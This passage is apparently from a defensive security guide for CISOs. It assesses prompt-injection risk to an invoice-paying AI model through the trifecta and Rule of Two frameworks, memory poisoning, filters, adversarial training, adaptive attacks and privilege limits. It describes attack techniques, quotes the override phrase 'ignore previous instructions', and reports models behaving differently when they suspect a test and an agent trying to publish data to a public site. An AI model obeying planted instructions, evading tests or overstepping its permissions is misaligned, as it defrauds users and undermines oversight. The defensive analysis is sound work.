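At the wholesaler, such an attacker could search for every supplier's bank details, email them out and write to suppliers from the company's own address. They couldn't release a payment, but they could change the bank account in a supplier's record and then draft a payment to the new account. The clerk would compare the draft with the record, find that they matched and approve it. Letting the assistant edit bank details saves some typing but makes the approval step ineffective. If the assistant can only read those details, the clerk's check is independent again.

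The rule needs no estimate of how often attacks succeed, so its result doesn't change when a vendor releases a better model. But it makes almost every useful agent look alarming, and it gives the same result whether an assistant reads ten outside emails a month or ten thousand.

David C also recommends a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice and ask when it will be paid, but not to see a competitor's prices, so an assistant reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to see those prices either.

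### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known tests give a quicker answer. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. The wholesaler's assistant has all three. Removing its email tool might not be enough, because data can also leave through a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link the user clicks, as EchoLeak showed. Vendors usually close such routes in their own products, but Willison points out that they can't protect a company that combines tools from different sources.

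The trifecta test covers only data theft. An assistant that couldn't send anything out would pass it but could still put a criminal's account number in a supplier's record.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third property to include changing state, which means altering data or systems. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

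- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

Meta's example is an email assistant, and the last of its three remedies suits the wholesaler best. The first is to read email only from trusted senders, but the wholesaler's assistant has to read supplier email, and a message from a hijacked supplier account would get through. The second is to work without sensitive data, but then the assistant couldn't prepare real payments. The third is to restrict its actions, so that it writes only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The wholesaler's clerk approves payments but not replies, so the design fails until someone also checks the replies or limits who can receive them.

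The result also depends on what counts as sensitive. Meta's diagram originally labelled any pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the second property covers every system that matters for security, so an agent without it could change things only in a harmless setting, such as an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, the wholesaler's supplier records are sensitive even if they contain nothing confidential, because payments depend on them.

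Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover outcomes it considers lower-consequence, such as misinformation in the agent's response, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Together, these two gaps could be expensive for a company that uses a payment assistant. The assistant could put a wrong account number in a draft payment, and a clerk who has already approved many drafts that day might approve it without checking.

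### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send as many emails as they like. Let p be the chance that one hostile message succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is about 63%. Even if each has only a 0.1% chance, the figure is nearly 10%.

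The same formula also shows how low p must be to meet a chosen level of risk. Suppose the wholesaler expects 1,000 hostile messages a year and would accept a 5% chance that any of them works. Then p can be no higher than about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that p is that low, a tester would need roughly 58,000 independent attempts without a success. Two hundred failed attempts would show only that p is probably below 1.5%.

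Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that p is constant, but published tests cast doubt on both assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model, and VentureBeat reports results for its successor, Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers two later models. The table compares the measured share of attackers who succeeded within several attempts with the share the formula predicts from the success rate on the first attempt.

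| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula's results are too high in every row, most likely because an average rate hides large differences between attacks. In an extreme case, a model that always obeyed one kind of hostile message and never obeyed 99 other kinds would have an average rate of 1%, but a hundred copies of the same message would succeed no more often than one copy. For a small open model that was very easy to fool, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that at least one of ten attempts would succeed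 99.6% of the time with different prompts and 93.6% of the time with the same prompt.

An attacker who learns from failures creates the opposite error, because p rises as the wording improves. Willison describes a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have success rates near zero. Attackers can also test an attack on one model before using it on another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time. The wholesaler's assistant helps attackers learn because it replies to their emails.

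The value of p also varies for a given model. GPT-5.6 Luna followed 2.94% of the hidden instructions in OpenAI's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In *MemoryDojo*, the same model followed plainly worded hidden instructions in 21–25% of the sessions where they arrived. Opus 4.6 often failed with a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real deployment, and the same is true of the other figures here.

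The formula still shows that a small p can leave a substantial risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts. It gives a rough upper limit on the risk from a spammer who sends the same text repeatedly, but it can underestimate the risk from an attacker who studies the replies.

### The same assistant with persistent memory

Suppose the wholesaler turns on persistent memory so the assistant can remember how each supplier likes to be paid. Its tools and permissions stay the same. Under OpenAI's checklist, CISOs should review an agent again when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. Memory isn't on that list, although the guide elsewhere includes memory poisoning among the threats to test for. Turning on memory warrants its own review because it changes most of the answers in the first assessment.

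| Question | Without persistent memory | With persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside text can influence a payment? | The email in this session and the stored records it leads to | Also anything the assistant saved from earlier emails |
| Whose payments can one hostile email affect? | Mainly those the assistant prepares in that session | Any that it prepares while the entry remains |
| Where would an investigator look? | The log of that session | The logs of every session since memory was turned on |

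The first column holds only if the company really keeps sessions separate and the assistant can't find old emails by searching the mailbox.

Under David C's rule, the attacker now also has the memory tool. They could save a standing instruction that a supplier has changed banks, or that staff don't need to query invoices below some amount. The rule about dropping privileges also becomes harder to follow. A session that loads something a supplier wrote should have only that supplier's privileges, but the software can't apply that limit if the memory entry no longer records who wrote it.

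Persistent memory also weakens the Rule of Two. Meta applies the rule within a session and treats a new session as having a fresh context window. The wholesaler might split the work so that one session reads email without access to the finance system, and another prepares payments without reading email. Each session then satisfies the rule. But if the first saves a hostile instruction and the second loads it, the attacker's text has reached the finance system. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger's commentary, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. If it does, an agent that reads outside email and saves memories already has two of the three properties. A simpler correction is to treat memory that could contain outside text as untrustworthy input whenever a session loads it. The payment session then has all three properties and needs supervision.

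Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds persistent memory to the trifecta as a fourth capability. The company warns that an attacker could split an instruction into fragments that look harmless when they arrive and do damage only once they are combined in memory. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security, so it has an interest in that argument, and the post offers no measurements.

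### How much harm can one hostile email do?

*MemoryDojo* measured both the session where hostile text arrives and the tasks that follow, so its rates allow a rough comparison. The expected number of harmful outcomes from one exposure is

s + m × r,

where s is the attack success rate in the session where the text arrives, r is the rate per later task, and m is the number of later tasks before someone removes the text. Without memory, only s remains.

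For the memory system A-MEM with plainly worded attacks, s was 25.27% and r was 21.02%. One exposure is therefore expected to cause about 0.25 harmful outcomes in its own session and about 2.1 more over ten later tasks. The table also includes two sets of runs that mixed four kinds of work and appear to have used tuned attack wording.

| Test conditions, A-MEM | Own session | Ten later tasks |
|---|---|---|
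| Memory empty at the start, one kind of work | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Memory empty at the start, four kinds of work | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Memory already full of harmless history, four kinds of work | 0.08 | 0.47 |

These are test rates and not forecasts for the wholesaler. The researchers delivered the hostile text in every run, and no clerk approved anything.

With a full memory, ten later tasks raised A-MEM's expected total nearly sevenfold and Mem0's about threefold, while Letta's did not increase. Turning on memory can therefore add almost nothing to the risk or account for most of it, depending on the product.

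The timing of the planted text also matters. In runs with one kind of work and tuned wording, the researchers tried planting it halfway through, when memory already held some earlier tasks. Letta's rate per later task fell from 46% to 7%, and A-MEM's fell from 44% to 32%, but Mem0's rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

The average of 2.1 is also not typical of individual runs, because the planted text tended either to have no later effect or to keep working. Of the plainly worded A-MEM runs, 45.7% included at least one harmful later task, and those runs had about 3.5 each. If each later task had carried an independent 21% chance of being harmful, about 75% of the runs would have included at least one. For the wholesaler, planted text that kept working would mean several payments going to the wrong account rather than one.

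### Delay, shared memory and missing evidence

The formula shows why detection matters much more once an assistant has memory. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ, quoted in *Unpacking Prompt Injection* (Williams, 2026), says an organisation judging acceptable risk should know what a manipulated model could affect, how soon the organisation would notice and how fast it could intervene. Slow detection always delays the recovery of the money, but if the assistant has memory it also increases m, because the assistant keeps drafting payments in the meantime.

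Rob O'Connor, a regional CISO at the technology company Insight, told IT Pro that the effects may not become visible for weeks or months. The wholesaler might find out only when a supplier asks why its last three invoices are unpaid.

If the whole accounts team shares one memory, everyone's tasks count towards m. If five clerks each run ten tasks before anyone notices the malicious entry, the expected number of harmful outcomes at A-MEM's rate with a full memory is about 2.3, compared with 0.47 for one clerk. This assumes the entry is as relevant to the other clerks' work as to the first one's. Separate memories would limit each malicious entry to one clerk's tasks, although the same hostile email could still reach several clerks.

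Poisoned agents still appear to work normally. In the *MemoryDojo* runs with a full memory, they completed almost as many of their legitimate tasks as clean agents, and Wang and colleagues found that most harmful results came without any unusual behaviour. Memory also makes a fraudulent draft harder for the clerk to trace. Without memory, the email that caused the draft is usually attached to it, but with memory, the attached invoice may be genuine and the wrong account number may come from an email last month that nobody has linked to the draft.

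Investigators face the same problem. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which the first session ended with a harmless-looking save and the second began with a legitimate retrieval. A tool that tracks information within one session captured only the second session and could not trace the retrieved information to its source. The agent's own explanation may not help either. In an example from *ZoneClaw* (2026), an agent followed a planted rule about outgoing email in a later session and named the wrong file as the rule's source. The wholesaler would need to keep its logs at least as long as its assistant keeps memories, or the record of the session where the attack began may be gone.

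### How likely is it at present?

There is little sign that criminals are sending many messages that target an assistant's memory. David Kasabji of Conscia told IT Pro that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that organisations have time to prepare. His statement is more credible because he works for a security company and has no obvious reason to play down a threat. But people would also be slow to notice an attack that takes months to surface and leaves little evidence. Microsoft has caught companies planting recommendations in assistants' memories, which shows that the technique is cheap enough for ordinary marketing.

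For now the wholesaler probably has more to fear from fake invoices aimed at its clerks than from instructions aimed at its assistant's memory. That affects what it should fix first, because some measures help against both. Kasabji recommends having a person check irreversible actions such as payments before they happen, so that no single poisoned memory takes effect unchecked. The wholesaler already has a clerk in that role, but the check works only if the clerk compares each draft with bank details that neither the assistant nor the email could have changed.

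## How much do filters and better-trained models reduce the risk?

The wholesaler's clerk can check payments, but nobody will read every supplier email before the assistant does. Companies therefore try to stop the model from following hostile text by screening what it reads, marking outside text as data, or choosing a model trained to ignore instructions in such text. Some of these measures cut the success rate of attacks written in advance from nearly half to below 1%, but most do much worse when the attacker can reword the attack and try again.

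### Screening incoming text

The simplest filter searches each email for banned phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and blocks any match. As David C warned, an attacker can always reword the text, and the filter also produces false alarms like those in Google's search of the web. Some attacks contain no suspicious phrase. A message saying that a supplier has changed banks can read the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it.

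A classifier is a better filter. It is usually a small model, trained on examples of hostile and ordinary text, that scores each passage, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A classifier can recognise new wordings if they resemble its training examples, but a threshold low enough to catch most attacks also blocks some legitimate messages. Suppose the wholesaler receives 10,000 emails a month, of which ten are hostile, and the classifier catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops nine attacks and holds up about 100 genuine emails, so roughly 92% of what it flags is harmless. Someone has to review the flagged emails, or some suppliers won't be paid.

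How well a classifier works also depends on the attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested several defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. They planted five kinds of prewritten attack in the content that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had to read, and ran 420 trials of each. A classifier called PromptGuard cut the success rate of a plain order to ignore earlier instructions from 25.24% to zero. It reduced the success rate of an attack that imitated the format of the agent's own tools only from 41.90% to 31.19%. The average success rate with PromptGuard across the five attacks was 10.29%, which hides this variation.

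When PromptGuard flags an email or document, it discards the whole item, including the data the agent needed. One of the five attacks imitates the special markers that separate speakers in a chat model's prompt. PromptGuard reduced that attack's success rate to 0.24%, but the agent then finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Without the filter, the agent finished 31.90% under the same attack and 61.86% when there was no attack, so the filter caused only part of the loss. At the wholesaler, such a filter would stop a poisoned invoice from redirecting a payment, but the invoice would also go unpaid. Anyone able to add a sentence to a shared document could cause the filter to discard the whole document.

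A demonstration without attacks could miss this drawback. On clean tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 63.92% with PromptGuard, slightly higher than without it. Llama-8B, another small model, dropped from 40.21% to 31.96%.

Added safeguards also help larger commercial systems, though not always by much. The 78.6% attack success rate given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface with 200 attempts allowed, was for the model alone. VentureBeat reports that the rate was 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards turned on.

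### Marking outside text as data

Marking leaves the hostile text in the prompt but tells the model how to treat it. The software might put each supplier email between tags and tell the model to treat everything between them as information, never as a command. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking makes injections harder, and even simple XML tags can help. A related technique repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the prompt ends with a legitimate instruction.

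The tags are also text, so the model has to learn to respect them, and an attacker can write something that looks like a closing tag or the start of a new message. In tests by He and colleagues, attacks on an unprotected Qwen3-4B succeeded 33.29% of the time on average. Tags reduced this to 29.14%, but had almost no effect on the attack that imitates chat markers (45.71% with tags, 46.19% without).

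Repeating the request worked considerably better, cutting the average attack success rate to 17.10%. The agent also finished more of its users' tasks under attack than it did without the defence, though its performance on clean tasks fell by about one percentage point. That is a good result for such a simple measure, but roughly one attack in six still succeeded. Tags may work better with larger models than with the small ones in this test.

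### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. In instruction-hierarchy training, they give the model examples in which instructions conflict and reward it for following the source with more authority. The operator's instructions rank above the user's, and text fetched by a tool has no authority. In adversarial training, they plant realistic attack instructions in emails or web pages and reward the model only if it ignores them and still completes the user's task. The second condition matters because a hostile supplier email may also contain an invoice that the model has to process.

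A buyer learns little from a product description that mentions instruction-hierarchy training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way, yet the five prewritten attacks succeeded against it 47.29% of the time on average. An attacker who could revise the attack text over up to 248 attempts hijacked the model on 37 of 40 difficult tasks.

OpenAI now does much more training of this kind. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated attacker that learned by playing against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was also tested in a replica of a public competition, on scenarios it had not trained on. It found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared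 with 13% for human testers.

One method an early version found was to write planted text as though it were the model's own reasoning. This exploits the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a passage's style affected models more than its label did. Such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. So training can greatly reduce a known weakness, even one that comes from how models process text.

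### What the system cards report

Model developers publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's summary (2026) of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, and an outside test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Agent Against Agent* by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026).

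| Model | Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks from OpenAI's GPT-Red tests | Average for a single query | Probably | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks chosen by the testing company Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | No | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,810 attacks | 15 per scenario | No | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding tasks | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
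| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo | About 10 | Yes | 86.7% |

The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of 40. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, since 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one would succeed only about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from attacks or situations that OpenAI's tests cover less well. A model is likely to score best against the attacker used to train it. Astra trained against GPT-Red's attacks, and its failure rate in those tests fell about eighteenfold from the previous figure of 3.77%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate fell only about threefold from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

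Rates from different reports also can't be ranked against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 27.0% in OpenAI's card but 20.0% in the comparison that gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0%. Comparing that 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would therefore exaggerate or understate the difference between the two models by an unknown amount.

Claude Fable 5's 0.41% is down from 2.09% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is a share of individual attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher. The figure also covers only coding, where Opus 4.6 had already done well. Anthropic is more cautious about the overall trend in its system card, which describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents. Mythos 5 did, however, have the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

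The Gemini result is for a 2025 model and doesn't show how well Google's current one resists attacks. The same automated attacker succeeded 53.3% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are also older models. The attacker learned its strategies on other models and needed no further training for a new target, so a company can't assume that an attacker must develop new strategies for each model.

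Even the figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 are for models that their makers have since updated, and a newer version isn't always more resistant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the limits on high-risk requests in both models after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse. Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, so this doesn't show that either model is easier to inject, but it is a good reason for a company to ask for results on the exact version it will use.

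Models have also become better at recognising tests. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it resists malicious instructions in a real supplier's email.

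OpenAI doesn't present its training as a permanent solution. In its account of GPT-Red, the company reports that further training kept turning up new attacks that break existing models, and it plans to combine automated attackers with human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, says that the problem is unlikely to be eliminated and that vendors therefore measure how difficult an attack is.

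### When the attacker can revise the attack

The test Willison described comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences. *AutoPI* also cites a test of eight defences for agents, in which attackers with access to the model's internals succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

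Since then, researchers have routinely included adaptive attacks in their tests. He and colleagues used a search method from the Nasr study. One language model proposes attacks, another scores how close each came to working, and the best ones become the basis for the next round. The table compares this method's results with those of the five prewritten attacks. PIPETTE is the team's own training method, and the other named defences came earlier.

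| Model | Training against injection | Prewritten attacks, average | Adaptive search, up to 248 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None added | 13.48% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 17.71% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy | 47.29% | 92.5% |
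| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 2.24% | 10.0% |

SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good against prewritten attacks, but the adaptive search hijacked the SecOPD model on 12 of 40 tasks and the PIPETTE model on two. Some of the increase between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks, because the researchers picked 40 on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. This doesn't affect comparisons between defences on the same model, since those defences all faced the same 40 tasks.

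These results are much better than those in the Nasr study, but the attacker was weaker. It ran on a model with only four billion parameters and had no information about how PIPETTE worked, whereas Nasr et al. adapted their attacks to each defence. He et al. acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

An attacker may not have to make all those attempts against the real system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red refined its attacks in the simulation, then used them on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. David C's advice to look for failed tool calls is still sound, but it may give little warning of an attacker who has rehearsed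 on a copy. Anyone who can buy the same assistant as the wholesaler can set one up.

### Why a larger collection of attacks may not help

Automated attackers produce thousands of working attacks, and a vendor can cite that number as evidence of thorough testing. He et al. compared two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by training each against Qwen3-4B on the same 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

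The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on the 40 difficult tasks, using three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection on 47.5% of tasks and the other copy on 27.5%.

Their explanation is that an automated attacker tends to find one trick that works and reuse it. The attacker might claim that the user's task is already complete and then give a new one, or disguise an instruction as an item on the agent's to-do list. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of the same trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

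PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that earlier ones don't explain. PIPETTE also produced the largest of the three collections, so size alone can't have made PISmith's collection less useful. The table gives the worst result among the three unfamiliar attacks for each collection. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and earns a reward for good outcomes, while in supervised training it copies recorded examples of correct behaviour.

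| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* correctly reports that PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of four tests, but only one of the differences is large. Each test had 40 tasks, so 47.5% against 27.5% means 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three tests, the results differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The evidence that PIPETTE's more varied attacks made better training material is stronger, since training on them gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four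 tests. But the researchers don't claim to have shown that variety was the only cause, and they haven't checked their automated measure of variety against human judgement.

The models in the supervised rows have the best security results but complete much less useful work. Llama-8B finished 40.21% of clean tasks before training and only 15.46% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. A model can be hard to hijack simply because it gives up whenever it sees something suspicious.

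The complete PIPETTE method avoids most of this loss by training the agent to make two checks before it acts. The agent looks for instructions in what it has just read, then confirms that each action it plans serves the user's original request. For example, the wholesaler's assistant could take the amount to pay from an invoice, but wouldn't follow an instruction in it to email somebody a price list. During training, the method also adds feedback on individual words to the score for the whole task. After training, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than before. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the share of user tasks finished during adaptive attacks fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%, depending on the attack.

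The researchers ran PIPETTE for only one round, so the attacker never practised against the improved model. Only the final tests could have revealed any weaknesses that the training introduced.

### What to ask about a block rate

Suppose a vendor tells the wholesaler that its product blocks 99% of prompt injections. The CISO first needs to know whether this means that a filter flagged 99% of the hostile messages or that the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted in 99% of trials. The second figure includes attacks that the model would have resisted without the product, so the vendor should also give the rate with the product turned off.

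A CISO also needs to know which attacks the vendor used and how they reached the model. Attack success rates in PromptGuard ranged from zero to 31.19% on the same model and tasks. Strong results against text typed into a chat window may not apply to instructions in an attached invoice, and TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks better than those arriving through tools and outside content. A useful test for the wholesaler would include email bodies, attachments and supplier records, and would count a changed bank account as a successful attack.

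A vendor that advertises testing against 10,000 attacks should be able to say how many distinct techniques they represent, describe several of them, and say whether the product was trained on the same techniques. Results on techniques held back from training are better evidence of how the product will handle a new attack.

The CISO should then ask how many attempts the attacker had on each task, whether it could see the results and revise its text, and whether it knew how the defence worked. If the attacker had only one attempt with prewritten text, the 99% is similar to SecOPD's result in the earlier table, where it let through 0.52% of attacks before adaptive search raised that to 30%. The vendor should report the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, because repeated attempts can turn a 1% failure rate into a substantial risk.

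To judge how much a product interferes with useful work, a buyer needs the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes without the product, with it, and with it during an attack. Finishing the user's task during an attack doesn't show that the attack failed, since the agent may have carried out the attacker's task as well. The buyer also needs to know how much the product slows the agent. DataSentinel, another detector that He and colleagues tested, raised the average time for a simulated office task from 4.4 seconds to 43.8.

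If the assistant has persistent memory, the vendor should also count attacks that succeed in later sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, the tuned attacks succeeded more often in later sessions than in the session when they arrived. The wholesaler could ask the vendor to plant a false bank account number for a supplier in one email, close the session, and then have the assistant prepare the next ten payments to that supplier.

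## Which design limits hold even when the model is fooled?

Some attacks get past every filter and kind of training, so a CISO also needs deterministic controls, which hold whatever the model outputs. A CISO can test one by assuming that an attacker dictates everything the wholesaler's assistant writes, then working out what the attacker could still do.

### Least privilege and dropped privileges

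Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. The assistant needs to look up supplier records and draft payments, but it doesn't need to edit bank details. Once the company removes that permission, no email can restore it. The attacker can still misuse every remaining permission, for example by drafting a payment for goods that never arrived or emailing contract prices to a stranger.

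The rule David C recommends goes further by reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The wholesaler's software could open each email in a session that can reach only the sender's invoices and purchase orders. A hostile supplier could then extract only information about its own account, and an unknown sender could extract nothing. The rule is harder to apply when a task combines several people's text. If a clerk asks for a comparison of three suppliers' quotes, a hidden instruction in one quote could tell the model to send the other two to a competitor, so that session shouldn't be able to send anything outside the company.

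Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

Most agents have more access than this. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports research by Cequence Security and EMA. In a survey of 205 infrastructure security leaders, described in SC Media's *The real crisis*, the incident rate was 76% where AI systems had excessive privileges and 17% where companies applied least privilege. Companies that restrict their agents carefully probably take other precautions too, so permissions may explain only part of that gap.

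### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Software can enforce an agent's limits only if it can distinguish the agent from the people and programs around it. SC Media's *Loss of control* reports that 21% of executives in Okta's survey relied on shared credentials or broad service accounts for their agents. If the assistant uses the accounts team's shared login, the wholesaler can't narrow or cancel the assistant's access without affecting the clerks, and the log can't show whether the assistant or a clerk acted.

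A separate identity helps only if the agent's tools are narrow as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives the example of an HR agent that only needs to summarise résumés but also has a general-purpose scripting tool. An attacker who controls the agent could use that tool to send the data out.

TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* recommends temporary credentials for actions that change something, each covering one task and expiring when the task ends. A thief who copies such a credential can do little with it later. But an injection acts during the task, when the assistant uses the still-valid credential on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker doesn't need to steal it. Short-lived credentials would not prevent a fraudulent draft during a payment run.

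### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

A sandbox runs an agent's code in isolation from the rest of the machine. Companies often combine it with an allow-list of the outside addresses the agent may contact. If a hostile email caused the agent to run a script that uploads the mailbox to a stranger's server, the connection would fail because the server is not on the list.

The attacker can still send data through any destination on the list. Both EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used an address that the vendor had approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar problem without an attacker. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Many companies have to allow such sites because their developers use them, and a list of domains can't allow a site's private projects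 while blocking its public ones. Anthropic's software therefore checks whether the particular destination is public before it lets code out. The wholesaler's assistant likewise needs the mail server, so the useful limit is on who can receive its email.

An allow-list can also be so broad that it limits almost nothing. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

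Sources differ on the drawbacks of sandboxing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that sandboxing the code of an agent that answers questions from a company database does not make it less useful, although private data could still leak through the answers and charts it produces. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Both can be right, since a database agent does the same job every day while a programmer's needs keep changing. The wholesaler's invoice assistant is closer to the database agent.

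### Checking each tool call

The model can also propose an action and leave the decision to other software. TechTarget suggests a deliberately "dumb" service that checks permissions before anything changes. At the wholesaler, that service could apply three rules:

- A payment may go only to the bank account in the supplier's record.
- The amount may not exceed the matching purchase order.
- An email may go only to an address the company already holds for that supplier.

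An attacker who controlled the assistant could still pay a genuine supplier too early or email false statements to one. They couldn't redirect the money unless the assistant could edit the records that the service consults. Checking only the format of an account number is much weaker, because a thief's account number also has the right number of digits.

Some research systems, such as Progent, work out the rules from each request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including Progent and the paper's own system, ROPE. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value to the user. The paper's automated attacker had six rounds to improve each injection, and the only feedback it received was whether the injection had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, it raised the success rate against the PIGuard filter from zero to 28.0% and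 reached 7.7% against Progent.

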